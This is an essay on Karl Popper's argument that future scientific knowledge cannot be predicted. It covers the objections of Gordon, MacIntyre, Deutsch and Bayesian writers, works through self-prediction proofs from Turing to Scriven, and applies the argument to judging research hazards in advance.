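# Can the future growth of knowledge be predicted, even in principle? Popper's argument and the forecasting of research hazards

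## Popper's argument and the questions one can ask about a future discovery

In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher of science Karl Popper argued that no rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow, because people cannot know today what they will know only tomorrow. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history either, since new knowledge changes it. Popper aimed the argument at political doctrines that predicted where society was heading. It also bears on the more practical question of whether anyone can tell, before a line of research begins, that its results could lead to catastrophe.

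### Historicism and the origin of the argument

Popper used "historicism" to mean an approach to the social sciences that takes historical prediction as their main aim, and that expects to achieve it by finding the "rhythms", "patterns", "laws" or "trends" beneath the evolution of history. (Historians often use the word instead for the practice of understanding each period on its own terms.) *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) lists his chief targets, from Plato through Vico, Comte, Hegel, Mill and Marx to the twentieth-century writers Oswald Spengler and Arnold Toynbee. Some of these thinkers foresaw progress and others decline. The clearest case is Marx, whose theory held that feudalism had to give way to capitalism, capitalism to socialism and socialism to communism, and that no society could skip a stage.

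Popper was briefly a Marxist in 1919. In an interview quoted in the essay *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, he described the doctrine as a trap: if science has shown that socialism must come, then anyone who resists it only adds to the violence along the way, so people have a duty to help it come. He therefore objected less to the failure of Marx's prophecies than to Marx having taught intelligent people that prophecy is the scientific way to approach social problems.

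The text took two decades to reach its final form. In his historical note to the book, included in the Turkish edition *Tarihselciliğin Sefaleti* (2017), Popper dates the main thesis to the winter of 1919–20. He had an outline by 1935, and early in 1936 he read a paper, "The Poverty of Historicism", to a private gathering at a friend's house in Brussels. Soon afterwards he gave a similar paper in the economist Friedrich Hayek's seminar in London. For some years he kept his criticisms of Marxism out of print because he feared weakening the forces opposed to Hitler. According to *The Open Society*, a chapter from UCL Press, he dropped that restraint when Hitler occupied Austria in March 1938. A philosophy journal rejected the paper, and *Economica* published it in three parts in 1944 and 1945. The English book followed in 1957.

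Popper added the argument about future knowledge last, in the preface dated July 1957. There he conceded that his earlier text had shown historicism to be a poor method but had not refuted it. He now claimed to refute it "for strictly logical reasons". He had published a first version of the argument in a 1950 paper on indeterminism in physics, but by 1957 he no longer found it satisfactory.

### The five statements

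The preface sums up the refutation in five statements. In paraphrase:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. We cannot predict the future growth of our scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. We therefore cannot predict the future course of human history.
4. There can therefore be no theoretical history, that is, no historical social science that would correspond to theoretical physics and support historical prediction.
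5. The basic aim of historicism is therefore a mistake, and historicism collapses.

Statements 1 and 2 are the premises, and the rest follow in a chain. Popper thought that even people who regard ideas as by-products of material conditions had to accept that knowledge influences history, and few critics would dispute this. McDonough gives the discovery of antibiotics as an example. He illustrates the step to statement 3 with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from population growth and limited resources. Malthus could not allow for what people would later learn about food production, land management and population control, and the starvation did not happen. The case shows that new knowledge can spoil a forecast, but not that every forecaster must be in Malthus's position. Popper needed statement 2 for that.

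He called statement 2 the decisive step because, if someone could predict discoveries, a historicist could include their influence in a forecast of history. Popper's short defence is that, if human knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* illustrates this with the internet. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood the internet and how it would work, it would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper considered the reasoning sound but admitted that it fell short of a logical proof. He offered a separate formal proof that no predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Critics have also objected to the short defence, mainly arguing that predicting a discovery need not mean possessing it.

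The wording also shifts from human knowledge in general in statement 1 to scientific knowledge in statement 2. McDonough points out this ambiguity and argues that the refutation works against Marx, who claimed to be doing science, but fails against Spengler, who relied on a kind of intuition. The difference matters little for forecasts about research, since research is meant to produce scientific knowledge.

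### Popper's restriction of his own claim

Immediately after stating the argument, Popper explained that it rules out predicting historical developments only so far as the growth of knowledge may influence them. He did not claim to have refuted every kind of social prediction. An economist, for example, can still test a theory by predicting that certain developments will take place under certain conditions.

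Popper's argument weakens some forecasts more than others. It does little to weaken a forecast of how many pupils will enter secondary school in five years, because the children are already alive and hardly any discovery would change their number. It is a much more serious problem for a forecast of how the world will generate its electricity in 2100, since discoveries made before then could change the answer.

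The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* describes a related distinction that Popper drew elsewhere, between conditional and unconditional predictions. Most predictions in natural science are conditional, of the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place". An unconditional prediction, such as the date of an eclipse, combines conditional predictions with a statement that their conditions hold. Over long periods this works only for systems that are "well isolated, stationary, and recurrent". The solar system comes close to meeting that description, but human society keeps changing and does not repeat itself. Popper therefore denied that success in predicting eclipses gives any reason to expect success in predicting revolutions.

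People tend to overlook the restriction when they apply the argument. *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives* opens by claiming that Popper proved it impossible to predict the future of humanity. It then uses this claim against longtermism, a philosophy that gives great moral weight to the far future, and against forecasts of superintelligent AI. Yet it also quotes Popper's restriction in full and accepts long-range climate forecasts because they rest on physical laws. Max Daniel, the researcher whom the essay answers, had argued that forecasting climate and forecasting AI differ only in degree. Sandberg (2021), in *Popper vs macrohistory*, a talk to the Oxford Karl Popper Society, also discussed where the Popperian critique goes too far. Much of this dispute depends on what "predict" means, because a person might want to know several quite different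 things about a discovery.

### Five questions about one discovery

A superconductor is a material that carries electric current without resistance. The superconductors in practical use today work only at very low temperatures. Suppose nobody has yet made one that works at room temperature and ordinary pressure, and an energy ministry wants to know about the prospects for such a material. The ministry could ask at least five questions.

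| Question | Kind of answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| What will the discovery be? | Content prediction | The material will be a particular compound, with a particular crystal structure, and a laboratory can make it by these steps. |
| Will anyone make it? | Occurrence prediction | Some laboratory will make a room-temperature superconductor. |
| When? | Timing prediction | A laboratory will make one by 2045. |
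| What would follow if it existed? | Conditional prediction | If the material made good wire, hospitals could run magnetic resonance scanners without liquid helium. |
| What could it not do? | Physical bound | No circuit made from it could deliver more energy than someone had supplied. |

Anyone who had a complete content prediction could make the material, and only the testing would remain. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argues in *The problem of future knowledge* (2012), almost as Popper does, that if we could predict discoveries in detail, we could make them in advance. But a prediction can also give only part of the content. A chemist might predict that the material will contain hydrogen, which narrows the search without ending it. Rescher describes a general trade-off between detail and security. Someone who estimates a tree's height at about 25 feet can be quite sure that it is within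 5 feet of that, and virtually certain that it is within 10. Similarly, the ministry can have some confidence in a vague answer but very little in a detailed one.

An occurrence prediction states that a discovery will be made without giving the recipe for it. Rescher is as pessimistic as Popper about predicting the details of future science, yet he sees "no inherent problem" in predicting that a certain discovery will be made. Such a prediction does require a question that somebody can already state. Nobody could have asked about room-temperature superconductors before 1911, when Heike Kamerlingh Onnes found superconductivity in cold mercury. Rescher holds that this is normal in science, since new research brings new concepts, and earlier researchers lacked the words for later questions as well as the answers. Newton could not have predicted the findings of quantum theory because he had no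 way to describe them. An occurrence prediction therefore cannot be about an unconceived possibility, meaning a theory, mechanism or danger that nobody has yet formulated.

Adding a date changes the evidence that a forecaster needs. The ministry's advisers might be nearly certain that someone will eventually make the material and still have no idea whether it will take ten years or two hundred. They would normally express a timing prediction as a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, such as 0.3 that a laboratory succeeds by 2045. The date also makes the prediction easier to test, because people can check in 2045 whether a laboratory has succeeded, while no number of failures would refute the claim that someone will succeed some day.

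Conditional predictions start from a described capability and work out its consequences, without predicting whether or when the material will appear. Popper expressly allowed this form of prediction. The description must cover the properties that the predicted use depends on. A brittle ceramic that stopped superconducting in a weak magnetic field would be useless for a scanner's magnet, even if it worked at room temperature in a laboratory. The further a consequence is from the device itself, the more other discoveries can affect it. Engineers can calculate how much energy a superconducting power line would save per kilometre, but a whole country's savings in 2070 depend on what else people have invented by then, so Popper's argument applies again.

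A physical bound is a limit, derived from accepted laws of nature, that holds for every design, so it requires no recipe, date or detailed description of the device. Popper treated scientific laws as prohibitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on his account, the law of conservation of energy can take the form "There is no perpetual motion machine". The ministry can therefore know today that, although a current could circulate in a ring of the imagined material for years, nobody could draw more energy from the ring than had gone into it. Such a bound could still be wrong, because the accepted laws behind it could be wrong. Popper held that even well-tested laws are provisional, and Rescher adds that people can judge what is possible only by the science of their own day. "Splitting the atom", for example, once sounded like a contradiction in terms.

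The same distinctions apply when the discovery might be dangerous. A hazard judgment is a statement, made before anyone pursues a line of research, about the harm that its results could make possible. A government might ask an AI system for one before funding a programme. Popper's own remedy for ignorance of the future was piecemeal social engineering, in which a society pursues one specific goal at a time, watches for unwanted effects and corrects them. This assumes that the society will still be able to make corrections, and after a catastrophe it may not be, which is a strong reason to want the judgment beforehand. Being a machine does not exempt an AI adviser from Popper's argument, which he meant to cover calculating machines and whole societies as well as individual scientists. But hazard judgments differ a good deal in what they require. An adviser needs only a physical bound to say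 that no device of a certain kind could release more than a given amount of energy, whereas saying that a project will stumble on an easy way to build a weapon requires knowing something about the content of a discovery that nobody has made.

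## Does predicting a discovery require already having it?

Popper defended the decisive premise of his argument in one sentence, which becomes a proof by contradiction when written out in full. Let K be a piece of knowledge that nobody has today, such as the fact that a certain compound superconducts at room temperature.

1. Suppose that someone predicts today, by rational methods, that people will first know K in 2040.
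2. To make that prediction, the forecaster must state K.
3. Whoever states K has K.
4. The forecaster therefore has K today.
5. People therefore do not first know K in 2040, which contradicts the supposition.

If steps 2 and 3 hold, the rest follows, so long as "people" includes the forecaster. A teacher can predict in detail what a class will know by next summer, because the teacher knows it already. An engineer sworn to secrecy can predict what the public will learn when the company publishes its patent. Neither case is a counterexample to Popper's argument, which concerns knowledge that is new to everyone. Steps 2 and 3 are more doubtful than the inference drawn from them.

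### Stating a discovery and knowing it

Step 3 confuses having an idea with knowing that it is right. Suppose a chemist writes down the formula of a new compound and says that it will superconduct at room temperature. If she is right, she has stated K completely, but she does not yet know K, just as a gambler who picks the winning number does not know that it will win. When a laboratory makes the compound in 2040 and measures its resistance, people come to know K, even though she wrote it down years earlier. Scientists have often confirmed earlier conjectures in this way, as when astronomers found Neptune close to where others had calculated it would be.

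A defender of Popper can repair the step. The chemist who makes a forecast does more than state K. She predicts that people will come to know it, and in the ordinary sense of the word people can know only what is true. She therefore cannot rationally be more confident that people will know K by 2040 than that K is true:

credence that people will know K by 2040 ≤ credence that K is true

If she gives 0.9 to the first, she must give at least 0.9 to the second, and she needs evidence today that justifies that figure. A confident, well-grounded content prediction therefore requires strong evidence for the discovery in advance. Someone with enough evidence to be certain of the prediction would also have enough to be certain of K, and so would already have made the discovery. This part of Popper's argument is sound, but it allows tentative content predictions. A forecast with a credence of 0.3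 requires only enough evidence to give K a probability of 0.3, and researchers often have that much when they choose which experiment to run.

Popper himself used "knowledge" more loosely. David Gordon of the Mises Institute, a libertarian research organisation, explains in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* that Popper meant roughly what people accept as part of science, mathematics and other disciplines. A sceptic can predict that a theory will become knowledge in this sense while thinking it false, so the inequality no longer holds.

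On the other hand, the looser sense makes step 3 more plausible. The physicist David Deutsch, a follower of Popper, describes Popper's view of science in an interview with the podcast host Joe Walker (*Against Bayesianism*). Theories are always conjectures, which don't have to meet any special requirement to enter science, and scientists criticise them and drop the ones that fail. On this view, the chemist who writes down her formula has already added a conjecture to science, so part of the growth she wanted to predict for 2040 has happened today.

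However, she has not brought about the test. For Popper, the growth of knowledge includes both thinking of conjectures and finding out which ones survive criticism. Nobody can predict the content of a new conjecture without making it, but scientists routinely predict the results of tests that nobody has run. Popper himself held that a theory must yield such predictions to be scientific.

### Describing a discovery by its question

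Step 2 requires the forecaster to state K, but people can refer to a piece of knowledge without stating it. Before an election, anyone can predict, without naming the winner, that the country will soon know who won. Likewise, an occurrence prediction can refer to K as the correct answer to a question, such as whether a certain compound superconducts at room temperature, and the forecaster need not know that answer.

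Whether an event can be predicted may depend on how it is described. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gives an example of this in *After Virtue* (1981), although he uses it to make a point about decisions. Identical twins who play chess have always made the same move in the same endgame. One of them is deciding whether to move his knight or his bishop when he hears that his brother faced the same position yesterday. He can predict that he will make the move his brother made, but not which piece he will move. Similarly, a forecaster can be confident that chemists will accept whatever answer a careful measurement gives, without being able to predict whether that answer will be "yes" or "no".

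Such a prediction is more useful for yes-or-no questions than for open ones. Both possible answers to a yes-or-no question can be stated in advance, so a planner can prepare for each. The answer to an open question may be of a kind that nobody has yet described. In 1950 a veterinary scientist could ask what caused scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep, and could list viruses, bacteria and poisons as candidates. Researchers now attribute the disease to a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold. The scientist could reasonably have predicted that someone would find the cause, because the disease determined what would count as an answer. But hardly anyone then could have predicted one of the discovery's practical consequences, that ordinary sterilisation of surgical instruments may fail to destroy such an agent.

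Forecasters can also describe an invention by what it does. Gordon mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. He regards such cases as attempts to find "wiggle room" in Popper's premise, and prefers to attack the premise directly. The wiggle room is important for practical forecasting, though, because a government can prepare for a device if it knows what the device will do. It may need to know the mechanism only to work out what else the device could do or how to stop it.

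### Does the argument show that unforeseen knowledge is coming?

Gordon attacks Popper's claim directly, arguing that it is true by definition. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that people will have but do not have now, then nobody has it now. But forecasters can still predict what people will later accept. Whenever they succeed, what they predicted does not count as future knowledge under Popper's definition.

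Gordon compares Popper to a professor who warns a class before a multiple-choice exam that they will not know some of the answers, because nobody can know an answer that they do not know. This reason is a truism, and it does not show that the exam contains any question the class cannot answer. Gordon argues that Popper's reasoning likewise does not show that people will ever know anything that we do not know now.

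The best Popperian answer is that Popper's claim was conditional. He said only what follows "if there is such a thing as growing human knowledge", as *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes him, and he took that growth as a fact. The evidence for it is strong. Gordon concedes that past generations failed to anticipate an enormous amount of knowledge, and says he would bet that things unknown today will influence history.

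This answer saves the argument, but the argument no longer rests on logic alone, as Popper had claimed it did. It also depends on the expectation that knowledge will keep growing and that the new knowledge will matter to whatever someone is trying to forecast. That expectation is itself a prediction about history. Eerik Lagerspetz reaches a related conclusion in *Predictability and the Growth of Knowledge* (2004). He reconstructs Popper's argument and defends it against several critics, but then argues that it rests on a weak form of historicism. A Popperian can probably accept this without much embarrassment, because expecting knowledge to grow does not require predicting what people will learn.

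Peter Urbach argued in a 1978 article that none of Popper's arguments against historicism is valid. His disagreement with Lagerspetz depends largely on what the argument about the growth of knowledge is meant to do. It fails as a purely logical refutation, for the reason Gordon gives, but as a warning to anyone whose forecast depends on future research, it needs only the modest factual premise that Gordon grants.

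The warning also creates a problem for social science. Rosenberg (1993), in *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*, sides with the logical positivists, the early twentieth-century philosophers who made prediction a necessary condition of scientific knowledge. He admits that nobody has stated the condition precisely. Philosophers still disagree, for instance, about what counts as a positive instance of a theory, and about whether explaining past facts is as good a test as predicting new ones. He considers these problems technical and continues to require that additions to scientific knowledge pass tests of predictive success. If he is right, social scientists face a difficulty wherever inventions drive events, because their work must yield predictions to count as scientific knowledge and they cannot foresee the inventions. They can, however, meet the requirement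 with conditional predictions, which Popper allowed.

Gordon also objects that even if nobody can know all the important developments in future history, people might know some of them, and the fall of capitalism might be one. He says there is an obvious Popperian reply but leaves readers to work it out. Presumably, the reply is that anyone who claims to know that capitalism will fall must also know that no future discovery will save it. McDonough gives an example of how a discovery could do so. Marx's own writings added to human knowledge, and capitalists could read them, learn where the system was weak and change their practices to prevent the revolution he had predicted.

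The forecaster therefore needs a reason to think new knowledge will not change the outcome. Such a reason is easy to give for school enrolment in five years, but hard to imagine for the survival of an economic system over a century.

### Inventing the wheel by describing it

In chapter 8 of *After Virtue*, MacIntyre develops the argument through a story he credits to Popper. Two people in the Old Stone Age are discussing the future, and one predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is. The forecaster struggles to find words for a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle, then realizes with dismay that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it.

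MacIntyre concludes that nobody can rationally predict a discovery that consists essentially of working out a radically new concept, because the prediction would have to contain the concept. He applies this beyond science, to the creation of tragedy in Athens and to Luther's doctrine of justification by faith alone. *Secular Stories Part 3*, in The North American Anglican, explains that he wanted to undermine the authority of bureaucratic experts who claim they can predict social life. Conceptual innovation is one of four sources of unpredictability he identifies, along with actions people have not yet decided on, the game-like character of social life, and accident.

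One objection is that people imagined flying machines long before anyone built one. MacIntyre replies that anyone with the concepts of a bird and a machine can combine them, so a flying machine was new but not radically new. He adds that Jules Verne predicted aeroplanes only in the way Mother Shipton, a legendary English prophetess, might have. Neither had rational grounds for such a prediction, and MacIntyre's argument concerns only predictions based on such grounds.

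The distinction between new and radically new is less clear than MacIntyre needs it to be. Someone who had moved stones on log rollers might have reached the wheel by combining familiar things, much as Verne's readers could combine a bird and a machine. In hindsight, most inventions look like combinations. Some concepts were arguably much further than others from anything people already had, but that is a difference of degree. A forecaster cannot easily measure the distance to a concept that nobody has formed.

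Even where the distinction is clear, the argument applies only to the extent that the concept is what's missing. In the story, nothing else is missing, because a person who understands what a wheel is can make one. For many other discoveries, people have the concept but lack the engineering or evidence, so a forecaster can describe the result in ordinary words without producing it. Physicists have had the concept of a fusion power station since the middle of the twentieth century, but describing one again brings nobody closer to building it. A medical researcher can ask whether an existing drug prevents strokes, and everyone understands both possible answers before the trial begins.

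A functional description also avoids part of the difficulty in the wheel story. The Stone Age forecaster could have predicted that someone would find a much easier way to move heavy loads. He could have had grounds for this if people had already found several improvements and were still looking for more. He could even have worked out some consequences, such as a village being able to fetch stone from a more distant quarry. He would have missed the potter's wheel, the water mill and the clock, because they depend on rotation, which is not part of the description "an easier way to move loads".

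MacIntyre himself allows some predictions about whether and when discoveries will occur. One regularity he lists as making social life partly predictable is that increasing the number of qualified scientists working on a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely. He also accepts that scholars can explain why some periods produce more discoveries than others. His claim is therefore about predicting the content of radically new ideas.

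MacIntyre also offers a weaker argument from mathematical logic. Suppose a computer program predicts which unproved formulas in some branch of mathematics will be proved within ten years, though not necessarily all of them. MacIntyre thinks such a program would contain a decision procedure for picking out provable formulas, and that a theorem the logician Alonzo Church proved in 1936 rules this out. But Church's theorem excludes only a procedure that gives the right verdict on every formula. A program that picks out some provable formulas is easy to write, since it could list correct sums with numbers so large that nobody has added them. A program could also assign probabilities to famous conjectures based on recent progress, without proving anything and with some mistakes, and no theorem about decision procedures forbids this.

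MacIntyre concludes that nobody could rationally have predicted the proof of Turing's 1930s theorem, on which much of computer science depends. That seems right about the proof itself, which introduced a new idea of what a computing machine is. But the question Turing answered had already appeared in a 1928 textbook by David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann, and a mathematician of the time could sensibly have expected an answer. MacIntyre says he cannot make sense of the suggestion that some genius might one day learn to predict radical innovation, but he does not claim to have proved that such innovation must remain unpredictable.

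### Deutsch on prophecy and probability

A forecaster who cannot say what a discovery will be might still give a probability that it will occur. Deutsch objects to this too, because he thinks any part of the future that depends on new knowledge cannot be predicted, even probabilistically.

He gives the example of someone in 1900 trying to forecast how the world would produce its energy. Scientists had only just discovered radioactivity, and nobody knew that it could be a source of power. If this person had learned by magic that nuclear power was coming, they might have concluded that the world would need far less coal by the middle of the century, so carbon dioxide would not build up in the atmosphere. They would still have been wrong, because they could not have foreseen the later ideas of an environmental movement that turned people against nuclear energy.

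Deutsch distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which does not. A good explanation, for him, is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is supposed to explain. Even a forecast of the orbit of Mars assumes that nobody will move the planet, and people might one day want to. Astronomers can still rely on the forecast because they can explain how drastically human powers would have to change to make it false. When Walker reminds Deutsch of a passage in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* about people achieving immortality within the next few lifetimes, he answers that if he put a date on it, he was prophesying and should not have done so. He would defend only the claim that no known law of nature requires people to die of ageing.

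Walker then asks whether people should set priorities using estimates like that of the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. "Absolutely not", says Deutsch, except where a good explanation supplies the probability. For example, astronomers can calculate the chance that an object from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth in the next thousand years. According to Deutsch, nobody can do the same for objects from the distant Oort cloud or from outside the solar system.

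People may well learn to deflect asteroids within a thousand years, so the chance of an impact that astronomers can calculate is a conditional prediction, which assumes that nobody intervenes. Ord's figure includes humanity's responses to the risks, and those depend on knowledge that people do not yet have. Deutsch has good reason to say that no accepted theory yields one in six, but it does not follow that people should have no credence at all. An official who sets a budget for pandemic defences implicitly treats the danger as more or less likely, and writing that likelihood down as a number at least lets others criticise it.

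Deutsch also rejects the philosopher Nick Bostrom's picture of technological risk, in which humanity draws discoveries like beads from an urn. White beads are beneficial, a black one would destroy civilisation, and if people keep drawing they will eventually pull out a black one. Deutsch replies that every white bead reduces the number of black ones, because knowledge, especially fundamental knowledge, protects people against dangers they have not yet met. He adds that many civilisations have perished for lack of knowledge and none from too much science.

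He is right that the urn's contents need not stay fixed. But that objection applies to one probability model, and a Bayesian could use another in which each discovery changes the danger from the next. His historical evidence, that no earlier civilisation destroyed itself with science, is also not very reassuring, because none had enough science to do so until the twentieth century.

### Expecting to learn without knowing what

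Bayesians have a more exact reply to the claim that future knowledge rules out present probabilities. They require a person's credence today to equal the average of the credences that the person might have after learning something, with each one weighted by how likely it is. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* gives the rule its popular name and derives it from the ordinary laws of probability. For a hypothesis H and a possible piece of evidence E:

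P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E)

Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.2 that the chemist's compound superconducts at room temperature. Next month a laboratory will run a test that is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not the compound works. One can picture the forecaster's credences as a thousand equally likely cases.

| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
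|---|---|---|---|
| Compound works | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Compound does not work | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The forecaster's credence should be 180/260, or about 0.69, after a positive result and 20/740, or about 0.03, after a negative one. The forecaster expects a positive result with probability 0.26 and a negative one with probability 0.74, so the weighted average of the two later credences is exactly 0.2. The forecaster can therefore be certain of learning something next month, and know how each result would change the credence, but have no reason to move from 0.2 today.

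Under the rule, a forecaster cannot rationally expect their credence to move in a particular direction on average. People sometimes summarise this, not quite accurately, as the claim that one cannot predict the direction in which one's beliefs will change. In this example the forecaster can predict with 74 per cent confidence that the credence will fall. The fall would be small, from 0.2 to 0.03, while the less likely rise would be large, from 0.2 to 0.69. Multiplied by their probabilities, both changes come to about 0.128, so they cancel. LessWrong's reference entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, which has the same title as the essay, describes this balance between a small chance of strong evidence on one side and a large chance of weak evidence on the other.

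The essay illustrates a violation with the witch trials observed by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of accused witches. Judges took it as proof of guilt if an accused woman fled, and if she stayed, they said the devil had held her back. If both outcomes would have made them more certain, they should have been more certain before she did either. Likewise, if members of a committee reviewing a research programme would become more worried if a pilot study succeeded and also if it failed, they should already be more worried than they say they are.

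The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a closely related rule in 1984, the reflection principle. It states that a person's credence in H today, on the supposition that tomorrow's credence in H will be x, should be x:

P today (H, given that P tomorrow (H) = x) = x

If the forecaster somehow found out that next month's credence would be 0.69, it would be reasonable to adopt 0.69 now. This principle applies when people expect their later selves to have learned more and to have reasoned well, so it has exceptions. Someone who knows that a drug will make them believe tomorrow that they can fly should not start believing it today, and someone who expects to forget what they had for dinner need not become unsure of it now.

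The reflection principle gives Popper's slogan a precise form. Someone who is certain today that good evidence will make them certain of H tomorrow must already be certain of H. Someone without that certainty can still have a credence of 0.2 in H today, and that credence is not defective merely because new evidence will replace it.

Deutsch has a more technical objection to the whole Bayesian account of learning, taken from two 1980s papers by Popper and the philosopher David Miller. Any hypothesis H is logically equivalent to two weaker statements taken together, "H or E" and "H or not-E". The evidence E implies the first. Popper and Miller regarded the second as the part of H that goes beyond the evidence, and they proved that E can never raise its probability. In the example, where E is the positive result, "H or not-E" is false only in the 80 cases of a false positive, so its probability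 before the test is 0.92. After a positive result, it falls to 0.69. Popper and Miller concluded that evidence never supports what a theory says beyond the evidence.

The arithmetic is correct, but critics dispute whether "H or not-E" is the part of H that goes beyond the evidence, since a negative test result would make it true even if the compound did not work. The dispute matters little to a forecaster. The ministry wants to know whether the compound works, and a positive result more than triples its credence that it does.

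A more serious difficulty is that some possibilities may be missing from the table. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* starts with a set of possibilities that exclude one another and together cover every case. The example meets this requirement because the compound either works or does not. Walker raises the general problem with Deutsch by citing the economist Ken Binmore, who builds on a distinction drawn by the statistician Leonard Savage between small worlds, where people can survey the possibilities before acting, and large worlds, where they have to deal with each one as it arises. Binmore thinks Bayesian decision theory makes sense only in small worlds, and much of future science looks like a large one.

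A Bayesian can cover the unknown part with an entry for "something else". The energy forecaster of 1900 could have listed coal, oil, wind and water power, and assigned a credence of 0.1 to a major source that nobody had yet thought of. That would have been sensible, and the rule about averages would have applied to it. But the forecaster could not have said how likely a given experiment with radium was to produce a particular result if "something else" were true, because that depends on what the something else is. Once physicists conceived of nuclear power, the forecaster would have had to divide the 0.1 between it and whatever remained unknown, and the ordinary rule for updating on evidence does not determine how. An adviser reviewing a research programme can likewise set aside some credence for a danger that nobody has thought of, perhaps judging by how often similar programmes have produced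 one, but cannot say what the danger would be or which safeguards would work against it.

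## What the proofs about self-prediction establish

In the 1957 preface, Popper supported the second statement with a formal proof about self-prediction that he had not yet published. Other philosophers and mathematicians have since constructed similar proofs. The best of them are sound, but they establish less than Popper needed, because a predictor that must fail on some questions can still correctly answer the one somebody is asking.

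### Popper's predictor

Popper published a first version of his argument in 1950, in a two-part paper called "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics". In his autobiography, *Unended Quest*, he traces the paper to his thoughts about the Oedipus effect, his name for the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts. He read an outline of the paper at Princeton that year. Einstein briefly agreed, while Niels Bohr argued that quantum physics was an altogether new situation and kept talking until only he and Popper were left.

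The longer version was sent for printing in 1956, as part of a *Postscript* to Popper's main work on scientific method. Operations on both eyes then kept him from correcting the printer's proofs, and *The Open Universe*, the volume containing the argument, was not published until 1982. According to *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, Popper credited the proof technique to a personal communication from Alan Turing in about 1950.

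Popper's immediate target was determinism. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that could calculate the entire future because it knew every force in nature and the position of every object. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed *The Open Universe* for the London Review of Books, thought that Popper wanted to refute this idea to make room for human freedom. He disagreed with Popper about freedom but found it reasonable to say that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty.

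Baczyński (1999), in *Refutacja determinizmu naukowego w ujęciu Karla R. Poppera*, sets out the steps of Popper's argument. Popper replaced Laplace's intelligence with a predictor, a physical machine that takes measurements of finite precision and calculates from them. He defined "scientific determinism" as the claim that the future state of any closed physical system can be predicted from inside the system, to any chosen degree of precision. One impossible prediction task is enough to refute this claim, and Popper chose the task of predicting all of the predictor's own future states.

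Popper illustrated the difficulty with a man who draws a plan of the room he is sitting in. A complete plan would have to show the plan itself, including the line he is drawing at that moment, but each new line adds something to the room that the plan does not yet show. A machine that records its own state has the same problem, since making the record changes the state. If the machine cannot predict itself, it also cannot predict its effects on its surroundings, so there will be some events around it that it cannot predict.

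This proof applies to the growth of knowledge because a predictor's future theories are among its future states. In *The Open Universe* it follows two sections on history and on the growth of theoretical knowledge, and Popper then uses it against scientific determinism. He adds an older argument, which he credits to Augustine, Descartes and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, about whether determinists can claim to hold their beliefs for good reasons.

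The philosopher Anthony O'Hear objected, in Baczyński's summary, that the argument concerns only knowledge about one's own knowledge. It does not show that a predictor must fail when it predicts something else. O'Hear meant this as a defence of determinism, but it matters even more for forecasts of research. An astronomer who cannot predict every thought she will have next year can still predict next year's eclipses. Popper had to treat the whole of science as one large predictor to get from the proof to the claim that nobody can predict scientific progress. He did extend the result to societies, but it implies only that no society can predict everything it will come to know, which leaves open whether a society can predict some of it.

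### A program that does the opposite

A few lines of computer code are enough to show why some self-predictions must fail. Imagine a program called Forecast. Its user supplies the complete text of any other program that is meant to print a 0 or a 1, and Forecast replies with the digit that the other program will print. Now a programmer writes a program called Contrary, which does three things:

1. It produces a copy of its own text. (Programmers have a standard technique for this.)
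2. It runs Forecast on that text.
3. If Forecast replies 0, it prints 1, and if Forecast replies 1, it prints 0.

| Forecast's reply about Contrary | What Contrary prints | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | The forecast is wrong. |
| 1 | 0 | The forecast is wrong. |
| No reply, however long it runs | Nothing | There is no forecast. |

Forecast may be right about every other program, and a more careful programmer could not have prevented its error about Contrary. But its makers can release Forecast 2, which runs the old Forecast, gets the reply 0, and correctly predicts that Contrary will print 1. Someone can then write Contrary 2, which runs Forecast 2 and does the opposite of what it predicts, and this can go on for ever.

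Turing used a construction of this type in 1936 to settle what people now call the halting problem. He asked, in effect, whether a single method could tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs for ever. If a checking program could do this, someone could write another program that ran for ever if the checker predicted it would stop, and stopped if the checker predicted it would run for ever. So no checker can be right about every program.

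The result concerns one method and infinitely many programs. It leaves open how many programs a good checker can get right, and plenty of them are easy. It also does not identify any program about which every checker must be wrong. Any given program either stops or does not, so a trivial checker that always says "stops", or one that always says "runs for ever", is right about it. (Knowing which of the two to trust is another matter.)

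Popper also used Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which can seem to be a stronger example. It shows that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, those axioms leave some arithmetical statement undecided. But mathematicians can often settle that statement by adopting stronger axioms, which then leave another statement undecided. Popper concluded that even if physicists found theories that were simply true, they would need an infinite sequence of them to answer every question. He added that such considerations do not prove that the world is undetermined and "only show the essential incompleteness of our efforts".

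### Scriven's contrary person

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, replaced the contrary program with a person who has to choose between several options and cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about which option he gets. He knows what information the predictor has, and he has enough computing power to work out what it implies. If it implies that he will choose the third option, he works this out and chooses another. The information therefore implies either a false prediction or none at all.

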